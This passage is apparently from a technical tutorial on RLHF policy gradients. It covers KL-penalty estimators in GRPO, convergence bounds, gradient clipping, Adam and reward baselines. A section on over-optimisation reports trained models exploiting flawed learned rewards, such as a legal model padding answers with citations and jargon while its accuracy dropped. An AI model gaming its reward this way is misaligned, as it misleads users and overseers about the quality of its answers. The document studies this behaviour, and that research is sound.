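The example treats a response as a single choice, but most software computes K1, K2 or K3 separately for each token and adds up the results. This does no harm when estimating the divergence, because the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions. However, adding up per-token terms can make the gradient wrong.

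An early token affects the log-ratios of later tokens as well as its own, because later tokens are conditioned on it. The full gradient therefore multiplies each token's score by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A token-level loss multiplies the score by only that token's log-ratio (or by 1 − w, with K3), because backpropagation holds the rest of the text fixed.

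Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is X or Y with probability 0.5 each under both the policy and the reference. The two models' distributions for the second token are identical after Y but have a KL divergence of 1 after X. The divergence for whole responses is therefore 0.5, and making X less likely would reduce it. If P(X) = σ(φ), its derivative with respect to φ is 0.25. But a token-level loss gives no gradient for φ, because the first token's log-ratio is zero.

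K2 gives the right gradient if you square the log-ratio of the whole response, but not if you square each token's log-ratio and add the squares. Token-level K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed next-token divergence at each position. But the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas the reversed divergence between whole responses would need text from the reference. As Tang and Munos point out, the result isn't the gradient of either divergence between whole responses.

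### Experiments near the reference and far from it

Token-level K3 in the loss is standard in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and many developers now use to train models on reasoning problems. A lot of training has therefore used this gradient, so the practical question is how much harm it does.

Tang and Munos first tested the codings on a problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute the exact gradient. When the only objective was to reduce the divergence, putting K1 in the loss increased the divergence, probably because noise moved the parameters at random. Putting K3 in the loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct estimate did. When they added a reward, training with the correct estimate got closer to J's best policy as the samples got larger. With K3 in the loss, the distance to that policy levelled off, and training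 instead approached the best policy for the reversed divergence.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and plotted the reward against the divergence from the reference. K1 in the loss did worst, because the policy moved furthest from the reference for a given reward. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. Tang and Munos suspect this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. The same happens in the two-response example, where at p = 0.45 the true gradient is −0.0497 and K3 in the loss gives −0.0500.

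To see what happens when the policy is further from the reference, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model, with no other reward. Token-level K3 in the loss now reduced the intended divergence only a little. A token-level loss with the right next-token gradient did reduce it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

### Which codings collapsed

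Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran a broader comparison, again with automatically checked answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with five fresh responses per prompt from the current policy and values of β between 0.05 and 1.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β on both models. K1 in the loss should behave like training with no penalty, plus some noise. It sometimes did, but Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for the values in between.

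K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably. Shah and colleagues compared the resulting models on mathematics tests and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training problems. K1 in the reward scored higher throughout, but the gains followed no common pattern:

| Relative gain of K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss | Mathematics | Science questions |
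|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16% | 4% |

In a separate test on Qwen with β = 0.1, they also put each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which gives the right gradient for K3 as well as K1. Every coding with the right gradient beat K3 in the loss alone, and K3 in both did best on the science questions. This suggests that the improvement here comes from the right gradient rather than some other property of K1.

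They repeated the comparison with asynchronous training, in which some processors generate responses while others update the policy. The responses then come from an older copy of the policy, and none of the codings gives an unbiased gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (higher levels allow older responses). Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with either K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. It was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even with β as low as 0.005. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again gave the better final scores.

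### How bad is K3 in the loss?

A biased gradient did not make training fail, and a fairly good explanation is that K3 in the loss still acts as a sensible penalty, although not the one in J. It pulls the policy's next-token probabilities towards the reference's in whatever contexts the policy reaches. This explanation does not apply to K3 in the reward.

It is less clear why K3 in the loss produced worse models. Shah and colleagues found that it kept the reversed divergence lower and the policy's choices more varied, but they say neither explains the difference in scores. The same β may not have restrained the policy equally under each coding. Larger values of β lowered the scores in their experiments, and in a separate test of predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training with no penalty did best. A coding could therefore score higher partly because it restrained the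 policy less. Tang and Munos's plots of reward against divergence avoid this problem, and they show little difference between the codings near the reference.

These experiments also used rewards that are hard to exploit, so their test scores are weak evidence of how well each way of coding the KL penalty protects against a flawed learned reward.

Some results favour the token-level losses. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2% across seven datasets, while WARP, an earlier method that penalises the divergence for whole responses, averaged 10.6%. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, so this is weak evidence about the penalty itself. Zhang and Ba argue that the whole-response gradient, although it is the correct gradient of J, is a poor choice for long chains of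 reasoning because it penalises each token for the divergence of every later token, and there can be thousands of them.

Moving the penalty into the reward can also go wrong because GRPO rescales the rewards of all responses to the same prompt, and a penalty added before this step alters the rescaling. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried this way. They therefore rescale the rewards first, then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this worked better than putting the penalty in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks, including 45% against 22% on the 2025 AIME competition (counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded). With a 4-billion-parameter model, it did worse on four of the six, and scored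 42% against 51% on the same competition.

The practitioner guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses K3 in the loss. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt a corrected version of K3. Given Yao and colleagues' results, though, GRPO implementations should add the penalty after the rescaling.

### Correcting K3

DeepSeek adopted such a correction for its DeepSeek-V3.2 model in 2025. It kept K3 in the loss but multiplied each token's K3 by ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy that generated it. This importance weight compensates for the age of the sample. It also fixes the direction of the divergence, because backpropagation goes through ρ as well. The derivative of ρ is ρ × score, so the product rule gives

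∇(ρ K3) = ρ × (w − 1 − log w) × score + ρ × (1 − w) × score = −ρ × log w × score.

The terms in w cancel, leaving the correct log-ratio. The correction matters even when the current policy generated the response, because ρ then equals 1 but its derivative is still the score. For response A in the example, the correction changes −1.2 to 0.467 − 1.2 = −0.733, the same value that K1 in the reward gives.

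The correction also removes some very large updates. If the policy samples a token that it gives probability 0.001 and the reference gives 0.5, uncorrected K3 multiplies that token's score by −499. With the correction and a fresh sample, the factor is −6.2. DeepSeek blamed the large factors for noisy updates that gradually worsened the model's text and made training unstable. It also found that mathematics needed only a weak penalty, or none.

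Zhang and Ba separate the effect of ρ's value from that of its gradient. With a stop-gradient around it, ρ would still correct for older samples, but the loss would again penalise the reversed divergence. For fresh samples, they use π_θ / sg[π_θ], the ratio from the surrogate losses. Multiplying this ratio by K3, or more simply by a frozen copy of K1, gives an estimate whose value and gradient are both unbiased for the next-token divergence.

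All of these corrections work on one token at a time, so they still leave out each token's effect on later tokens. DeepSeek's weight corrects for the token being sampled from an older policy, but not for the preceding text being sampled from that policy too.

### Averaging exactly over the next token

K1, K2 and K3 use only the probabilities of the sampled token at each position. A program can instead calculate the exact divergence at each position from both models' full next-token distributions, and sample only the preceding text. Amini and colleagues add up these exact divergences along each sampled response and prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased and never has higher variance than K1. It also can't be negative. In the film-review experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

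Backpropagating through the exact divergences alone would again omit each token's effect on later text from the gradient. Amini and colleagues therefore include a second term, which multiplies the divergence at each position by the score of the text leading up to it. In the example with the tokens X and Y, this term supplies the missing 0.25.

They tested the method in RLHF-style training, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Over five runs with each method, the exact average gave consistently high rewards and moderate divergences, while results with the sampled log-ratio varied widely. They then trained 18 models with each method at different values of β. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the exact average.

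The extra arithmetic is small compared with running the model, but the memory is a problem. Modern vocabularies often contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and the program has to store a number for each token at every position, for both models. Zhang and Ba reduce this by calculating the divergence exactly for the k most probable tokens and sampling one token to stand for the rest. Adding the two pieces gives the right value but the wrong gradient, because scores cancel only over the whole vocabulary. Zhang and Ba therefore add a correction term that has zero value but a nonzero derivative. With k = 32, the reversed divergence averaged 42.3% on their search tasks, compared with 34.8% for sampled K3 and 36.4% for the intended divergence. The gradient closest to J therefore did not give the best test scores on these tasks.

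Exact averaging doesn't remove rounding errors, which matter most at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are almost identical. If a response's log-ratio is 0.0001, K3 is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the rounding error in w can be ten times as large. Amos shows that the exact sum has a similar cancellation problem and gives more accurate formulas for both K3 and the exact sum. Amos tested the arithmetic, not full training runs, and notes that the reward gradient may be large enough to hide these errors.

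## What does an unbiased gradient guarantee about training?

An unbiased gradient estimate can still have the wrong sign at most individual steps. In the two-response example at p = 0.2, adding 1 to both rewards gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The expected gradient is still 0.16 because the scores average to zero. But sampling A now gives an estimate of 1.6, and sampling B gives −0.2. With one response per step, four steps out of five on average move θ in the wrong direction. Training can still succeed because the errors partly cancel over many steps.

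### Why errors cancel over many steps

Stochastic gradient ascent repeats the update

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η g_k,

where g_k is the gradient estimate from the kth batch and η is the step size, or learning rate. Each estimate is the true gradient plus an error whose expected value is zero, whatever happened in earlier steps. While the gradient stays roughly constant, K steps add up to K times the gradient, but the errors add up to only about √K times the size of one error.

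In the example, the typical error is 0.72, 4.5 times the gradient. With η = 0.01, 100 steps raise θ by about 0.16, and the typical error in that total is 0.072. The steps have to be small because a large step can move θ to where the gradient is quite different before the errors have cancelled.

### A bound on the average gradient

The standard guarantee assumes that J is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance θ moves. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the gradient estimate, added up over all parameters, and let Δ be the most that J could still improve from its starting value. If η ≤ 1/L, then over K steps

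average of E‖∇J(θ_k)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηK) + Lησ².

The proof follows one step at a time. Smoothness limits how far J can fall below a straight-line prediction:

J(θ_{k+1}) ≥ J(θ_k) + η ∇J(θ_k)·g_k − ½Lη²‖g_k‖².

Now average over the batch. The mean of g_k is the true gradient, and its mean squared length is at most ‖∇J‖² + σ². Since η ≤ 1/L, this gives

E[J(θ_{k+1})] ≥ J(θ_k) + ½η‖∇J(θ_k)‖² − ½Lη²σ².

Each step raises the objective by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, minus at most a fixed amount lost to noise. The total gain over K steps cannot exceed Δ, so summing over the steps and rearranging gives the bound.

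The first term shrinks as training goes on but the second does not, so with a constant step size η the parameters keep jittering. A smaller η reduces the jitter but slows progress.

Larger batches reduce the second term. If σ² is the variance from one response and the N responses in a batch are independent, the batch estimate has variance σ²/N. With the best choice of η, the bound becomes 2σ√(2ΔL/(KN)), which depends only on the total number of responses, KN. Doubling the batch and halving the number of steps leaves it unchanged, because a less noisy gradient allows larger steps. This trade stops working once η reaches 1/L. From then on, the first term is 2ΔL/K, and only more steps can reduce it. (Responses to the same prompt are not fully independent draws, so in practice the variance falls more slowly than 1/N.)

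Nobody knows L, σ² or Δ for a large language model, so developers cannot use the bound to plan a run. It still describes how step size, batch size and run length trade off.

### What bias adds

Suppose the mean of the gradient estimate is off by a vector of length at most b. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, show that the bound then gains one more term:

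average of E‖∇J(θ_k)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηK) + Lησ² + b².

Neither longer training nor larger batches reduce b². The term also can't be made smaller in general, because biased training settles where the bias exactly cancels the gradient. This is why training with the K3 loss settled at p = 0.95 in the two-response example with β = 0.1, even though J still has a gradient of 0.032 there.

If the size of the bias is always at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of the gradient's, the bias shrinks to zero as the gradient does, and Ajalloeian and Stich prove that training still reaches a point where the gradient is zero. A constant bias, however, can do more harm than the bound suggests. In one of their examples, the true slope is 1 and the bias is 2 in the opposite direction, so the parameter keeps moving the wrong way. The squared gradient never exceeds 1, as the bound allows, but the objective gets worse without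 limit.

### Small gradients at bad policies

Even when the gradient estimate is unbiased, the guarantee only bounds the size of the true gradient, which can be small at a bad policy. In the example with rewards 2 and 1, with η = 1, 64 responses per step and 1,000 steps, the bound on the mean squared gradient is about 0.0025, which corresponds to a gradient of 0.05. The gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the response with reward 2, so it equals 0.05 when the policy gives that response about 95% of the time, but also when it does so only about 5% of the time.

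The guarantee also applies to an average over the whole run, not to the final policy. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013) gets a result for a single set of parameters by stopping at a randomly chosen step. As *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes it, Pang and Jin's 2025 guarantee for GRPO's KL-penalised objective is of the same general kind, a bound on the expected squared gradient.

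Convergence to the best policy needs more assumptions, and it can be extremely slow even without gradient noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE with exact gradients and one parameter per response. It constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. Training raises the average reward at every step but drives the probability of the best response close to zero, after which the reward barely improves for a very long time. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

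This can happen because the gradient for each response's parameter is proportional to that response's current probability. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses:

| | Best | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probability before the step | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| Probability after one exact step with η = 1 | 0.097 | 0.741 | 0.162 |

The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the best response becomes rarer. The good response is seven times as common as the best one, so its parameter rises faster.

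A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. Huang and colleagues point out that β has to be small for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has become very rare. This is compatible with positive results such as *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026), because linear convergence means that the distance to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, and that factor can be very close to 1. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) attributes very flat regions in the objective to the softmax, the function that language models use to turn numbers into probabilities, and proves better convergence rates for other functions in small problems.

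Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong but repeatedly replace the reference with the latest policy. For models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features, they prove that several such algorithms reach near-optimal reward in a number of steps that depends on how often the starting model gives the best response. But the penalty no longer ties the policy to the original reference, so the resulting policy maximises the reward alone, which is a drawback if the reward is unreliable.

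### Same mean, same variance, different outcome

The bound uses only the mean and variance of the gradient estimate, but two estimators can match on both and still lead to different policies. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction* by subtracting different baselines from the reward. A baseline is a number that leaves the expected gradient unchanged, like the 1 added to both rewards above. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimizing value give the same variance.

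In one experiment, a policy learned to choose among three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, using a baseline either 0.5 above or 0.5 below the value that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action. With the lower one, the policies quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, whereas a high baseline makes it more likely to try another.

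These runs used the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient and makes the update very large when the policy samples an improbable action. In the two-response example with rewards 2 and 1, it lowers θ by at least η every time the policy samples B. Starting from p = 0.2 with η = 1 and one response per step, the policy has about a 72% chance of never sampling A. With the ordinary gradient, each B lowers θ by only ηp, which shrinks as A becomes rarer, so the policy eventually samples A again. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges in their two-action problem, although the baseline had a similar influence in their experiments with it.

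In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) found that the natural gradient can reach the best policy with probability 1 even though its variance is unbounded, provided the baseline is the policy's average reward and the step size is suitable. They conclude that the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

These failures don't carry over directly to language models, because training one with the exact natural gradient would require inverting a matrix with a row and column for every parameter. Still, they show that a policy's influence on the data it later trains on can matter as much as the noise in any one gradient.

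### Adam and gradient clipping

The bound also assumes that the program adds η times the gradient estimate to the parameters. Most programs first apply nonlinear operations to the estimate. Linearity of expectation does not apply to these operations, so an unbiased gradient need not produce an unbiased update.

Gradient clipping is a simple case. It shrinks any gradient estimate longer than a threshold c to length c. In the example with rewards 2 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 reduces the estimate for A from 1.6 to 0.5 and leaves the estimate for B at −0.2. The average update becomes 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06, which has the wrong sign because clipping shrank the rare, large estimates that had outweighed the common, small ones.

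Larger batches reduce the effect of clipping. The average over 16 responses exceeds 0.5 less than 3% of the time, so clipping rarely changes it. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) proves that clipping can leave a gradient of order σ or σ²/c, whichever is smaller, where σ² is the variance of the estimate before clipping. Smaller steps do not remove this error. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) shows that the average clipped gradient still points in a useful direction if the threshold is large enough compared with the noise. Setting the threshold from the gradients themselves does not always solve the problem. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping at the median gradient size leads to the wrong answer.

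Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If both averages covered only the current step, Adam would use only the sign of each gradient estimate, and the average update in the example would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, again in the wrong direction. When the average of the squares covers many steps, the divisor hardly varies from step to step and the distortion is small.

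*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this for the simple problem of finding the mean of random data that take two values. With suitably shrinking steps, plain stochastic gradient descent always finds the mean, but Adam finds it only if the data are symmetric. For a broader class of problems with a single well-behaved optimum, the paper shows that Adam's error shrinks in proportion to the batch size, and also shrinks as Adam averages the squared gradients over more steps. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) proves that, for any fixed batch size, Adam fails on some problem. The two results are consistent because larger batches help on a given problem, but no batch size is large enough for every problem.

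RLHF objectives don't belong to the class that Dereich and colleagues analyse, but RLHF gradients can easily be asymmetric, for instance when a good response is rare and produces a large update. Plain gradient ascent may be a practical alternative to Adam. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that it matched or beat a standard version of Adam in reinforcement learning for language models, mostly with automatically checked rewards. This was surprising because plain gradient ascent is known to work poorly for supervised training of large models.

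### Unbiased for which reward?

So far the reward could have been anything. In RLHF it is the learned reward r̂, and an estimate that is unbiased for J is unbiased for the objective that r̂ defines. Write r for a reward that correctly describes what people want. As an estimate of the gradient of the intended objective, with r in place of r̂, the same calculation has bias

E[ (r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)) × score ].

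The batch size does not appear in this expression. A reward model's error on a given response is the same every time, so averaging over more responses only makes the estimate of the mistaken objective more precise. Like any other bias, this one adds b² to the bound for the intended objective.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error in r̂ is harmless. Errors that vary between responses are harmful because training can increase the learned reward by making overrated responses more common.

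More human comparisons can improve r̂, while more generated responses improve the estimate of its average. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) uses this separation to explain why RLHF needs relatively little human data. Its algorithm updates the reward estimate from comparisons, then keeps it fixed through many policy updates that need samples but no new human comparisons.

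### Noisy judges

A reward can also be random. For example, a language model may grade the same response 7 on one occasion and 9 on another. The gradient estimate remains unbiased if the mean grade, given the prompt and response, equals r̂(x, y), because the estimate multiplies the grade by the score and so its expected value depends only on the mean grade. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proves the corresponding fact for the objective, that when rewards are random, a policy's average reward depends only on each response's mean reward.

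Suppose a judge should give A a 1 and B a 0, but gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random. The mean grades are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected gradient falls from 0.16 to 0.128 but still has the right direction. If the judge instead passes wrong answers more often when they sound confident, confident wrong answers get a higher mean grade than other wrong answers, and averaging more grades will not remove that difference.

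Random grades add variance, and a good response that gets a low grade by chance can produce an update in the wrong direction. Mei and colleagues had to reduce the step size in their analysis for this reason. The argument fails if the program transforms the grades nonlinearly before using them.

### When a higher learned reward means a worse policy

A learned reward can be useful at first and harmful later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model is partly influenced by an irrelevant feature, so it gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose the reference policy chooses them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The best policy for J at each β is then:

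| | Probability of the third response | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01 | 0.552 | 0.748 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.594 | 0.833 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.623 | 0.836 |
| β = 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.630 | 0.639 |
| β = 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As optimisation gets stronger, the learned reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then falls below its starting value. Both averages are exact, so they contain no sampling error. Weak optimisation mostly replaces the second response with the first, which is a real improvement, but strong optimisation shifts the policy towards the rare response that the reward model overrates.

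Researchers call this over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human labellers to compare up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on its labels. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from the reference, measured by KL divergence. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. Allowing the policy to move further then brings no benefit and may do harm. They optimised the policy by picking or reweighting the reference's responses, without gradient steps, so gradient noise cannot explain the result.

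Recent training runs show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, a 2026 study of rewards based on grading checklists, a model trained on medical questions was evaluated on a separate, difficult test. Its independent score rose to 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while its training-style score on the same test kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

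*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a model was trained on legal reasoning using GRPO and a flawed reward. Of its answers to 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew longer and filled with citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the estimated KL divergence was still below 0.01. So a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe from over-optimisation.

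The remedies change the reward or the objective. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the reward to hedge against possible errors in the reward. Their policy's true reward, again measured by a stronger reward model instead of people, peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

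### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be hard to learn from. If r̂ gave A 0.01 and B 0 in the two-response example, it would rank them correctly, but the gradient would be 0.0016, a hundredth of its former size. A gradient that small would easily satisfy the bound from the first step, even though the policy would still choose A only 20% of the time.

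Multiplying the rewards by 100 would fix this case. It would not help if r̂ gave nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, and very different rewards only to responses it almost never produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of r̂ over the policy's responses to a prompt (not the variance of the gradient estimate). They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold smaller variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof uses exact gradients, so larger batches would not help.

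To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, again using a strong reward model as the true reward. One was a compressed version of the true reward, which ranked responses identically and was therefore perfectly accurate, but gave them smaller differences in reward. After all rewards were put on a common scale, the compressed reward had a variance of 0.11. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of such responses correctly. The policy's true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned reward even increased the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

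Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of models, and the second is negative partly because the set deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model under which the policy improved slowly. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every starting policy, but it did not produce a higher true reward because it was inaccurate.

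## How noisy is the gradient estimate, and what does a baseline do?

The convergence bound takes σ², the variance of the gradient estimate, as given. We can calculate σ² for the score-function estimate, and it changes when we add a constant to every reward, even though this doesn't change the best policy. Subtracting a baseline can reduce the variance, but the usual baseline is not the best one and can even increase it.

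### The variance from one response

Take a single prompt and a single response. Write r for the response's penalised reward, s for its score, and ∇J for the gradient of the average reward on that prompt. As in the convergence bound, the variance of the estimate r × s is added up over all parameters. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so

Var(r s) = E[r²‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖²,

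where ‖s‖² is the squared size of the score, the sum of the squares of its entries.

In the two-response example with p = 0.2 and β = 0, the estimate is 0.8 for A and 0 for B. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8² − 0.16² = 0.1024, so the typical error is 0.32, twice the gradient of 0.16. Adding 1 to both rewards raises the variance to 0.5184, even though the difference between the rewards is unchanged. The variance formula contains r², so adding a large constant to the reward makes every estimate noisier.

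The prompts in a batch also have different expected gradients. This adds variance that no baseline can reduce, because a baseline does not change any prompt's expected gradient.

### Why a baseline doesn't change the mean

With a baseline b, the estimate becomes (r − b) × s. The baseline may be a constant, it may depend on the prompt, and it may even be random. The only requirement is that, once the prompt is known, b is independent of the response whose score it multiplies. Then

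E[b s | x] = E[b | x] × E[s | x] = 0.

Because b and the score s are independent, the average of b × s equals the average of b times the average of s. The average of s is zero, so subtracting b × s leaves the expected gradient unchanged, even if b is a poor choice of baseline.

Without the independence condition, b could be the response's own reward, and then r − b would be zero for every response and the policy would learn nothing.

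Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treat the baseline as a control variate, a standard device for reducing noise in simulations, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*. This method subtracts a random quantity whose average is known, here b × s, which averages zero. Subtracting it cancels much of the noise if it tends to be high when the original estimate is high, but adds noise otherwise.

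### The best constant

The variance with a baseline is E[(r − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖². Only the first term depends on b, and expanding it gives

E[r²‖s‖²] − 2b E[r‖s‖²] + b² E[‖s‖²].

This is a quadratic in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum,

b* = E[‖s‖² r] / E[‖s‖²].

The best baseline, b*, is a weighted average of the rewards r that gives more weight to responses with a large score s. Those responses move the parameters furthest, so keeping r − b small matters most for them. Greensmith and colleagues also show that any other constant b adds exactly E[‖s‖²] × (b − b*)² to the variance.

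The expected reward E[r] is the unweighted average. The gap between the two is

b* − E[r] = Cov(r, ‖s‖²) / E[‖s‖²],

so they coincide only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score. With two responses they can be far apart. The score is 1 − p for A and −p for B, so the rarer response has the larger score, and the weights work out to

b* = (1 − p) × r_A + p × r_B.

This is the expected reward with the two probabilities swapped. Peter Dayan found this formula in 1990. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is p and the best baseline is 1 − p:

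| Probability of A | Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1024 |
| 0.2 | Expected reward, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0576 |
| 0.2 | Best, 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.8 | Expected reward, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.0576 |
| 0.8 | Best, 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The average estimate is 0.16 in every row. With the best baseline, both responses give exactly the true gradient, but this depends on the example having only two responses and one parameter. A real model has far too many responses and parameters for a single baseline to make all the estimates agree.

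### Is the expected reward optimal, and does it always help?

Papers on language models often say that the expected reward is the optimal baseline. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) state that it minimises the variance, and give the resulting variance as the variance of the reward times E[‖s‖²]. At p = 0.2 that formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256, less than half the true value of 0.0576. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also calls the expected reward optimal, and says that subtracting a baseline provably lowers the variance. The lower half of the table contradicts both claims. At p = 0.8, using the expected reward as the baseline makes the variance nine times as large as with no baseline.

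One likely origin of the optimality claim is a theorem about a different problem. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013, dating from 2001) studies a learner that acts forever and receives a reward after every action. The gradient estimate multiplies each action's score by the sum of all later rewards, discounted so that distant ones count for less. As the discounting gets weaker, most of that sum comes from rewards too far in the future to be related to the action. The correlation between reward and score size therefore fades, and the best constant baseline approaches the average reward. In a test problem with three states, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward under heavy discounting and very close to the average under light discounting. This limit does not apply to a language model's response, which gets one reward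 and then ends.

Using no baseline is the same as setting b = 0. The formula for the added variance therefore implies that using the expected reward as a baseline reduces the variance exactly when the expected reward is closer to b* than zero is. In the example, this happens when p is below 2/3.

More generally, when rewards are 1 or 0, b* is the share of the total squared score that comes from correct responses. The condition then simplifies, and the expected reward helps if the average squared score of correct responses is more than half the average over all responses. At p = 0.8 these averages are 0.04 and 0.16, so the condition fails.

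If the rewards are all far from zero compared with the differences between them, subtracting the expected reward always reduces the variance. The expected reward and b* are both weighted averages of the rewards, so they lie close together and far from zero. With rewards of 2 and 1 at p = 0.8, subtracting the expected reward cuts the variance from 0.2304 to 0.0576. A learned reward has an arbitrary zero point, so using no baseline amounts to using an arbitrary one, which could be terrible. Subtracting the expected reward makes the variance independent of the zero point, which is a good reason to do it even when it isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance.

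### Leave-one-out and the group mean

Nobody knows the expected reward for a given prompt, so it has to come from somewhere. If training draws G responses to each prompt, the other responses supply an estimate. The leave-one-out method, usually called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), gives response i the baseline

b_i = the average reward of the other G − 1 responses to the same prompt.

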